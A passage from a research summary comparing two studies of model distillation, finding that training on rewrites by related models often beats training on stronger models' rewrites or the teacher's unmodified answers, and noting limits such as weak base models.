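Koh and colleagues also had stronger models from other generations or families do the rewriting. On tool use, 97.5% of their rewrites had the right final answer, compared with 82.9% for the related models. But students trained on the stronger models' rewrites scored 53.3% on average, compared with 57.9% for those trained on the related models' rewrites. In chemistry, they scored 2.5 points lower. The related models also used only about a tenth to a half of the computation. In individual comparisons, a stronger outside model sometimes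 gave slightly better results, so similarity does not always outweigh quality.

Both studies found that ordinary on-policy distillation was often not the best choice, and that text close to the student's own worked better than the teacher's unmodified answers. The students' ability is a likely reason for the differences between their results. Zhao and colleagues found that a student's own answers were better training material than the teacher's. Koh and colleagues found that very small models restated demonstrations correctly only about 60% of the time, so a larger model had to do it. The tasks in Koh's study also depended more on new information, which a student can't supply by itself.

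When Zhao and colleagues started from a base model that had not learned to follow instructions, its stored answers were too weak, and fresh ones worked better. This exception in their study is the most relevant result for a poorly aligned model. Reusing the first batch of answers preserves its faults as well as its familiar style. SynthSelf avoids this problem because the demonstrations supply the content, but it needs a correct demonstration for every training example and a larger model related to the student. Koh and colleagues also tested it only on models that could already follow instructions.
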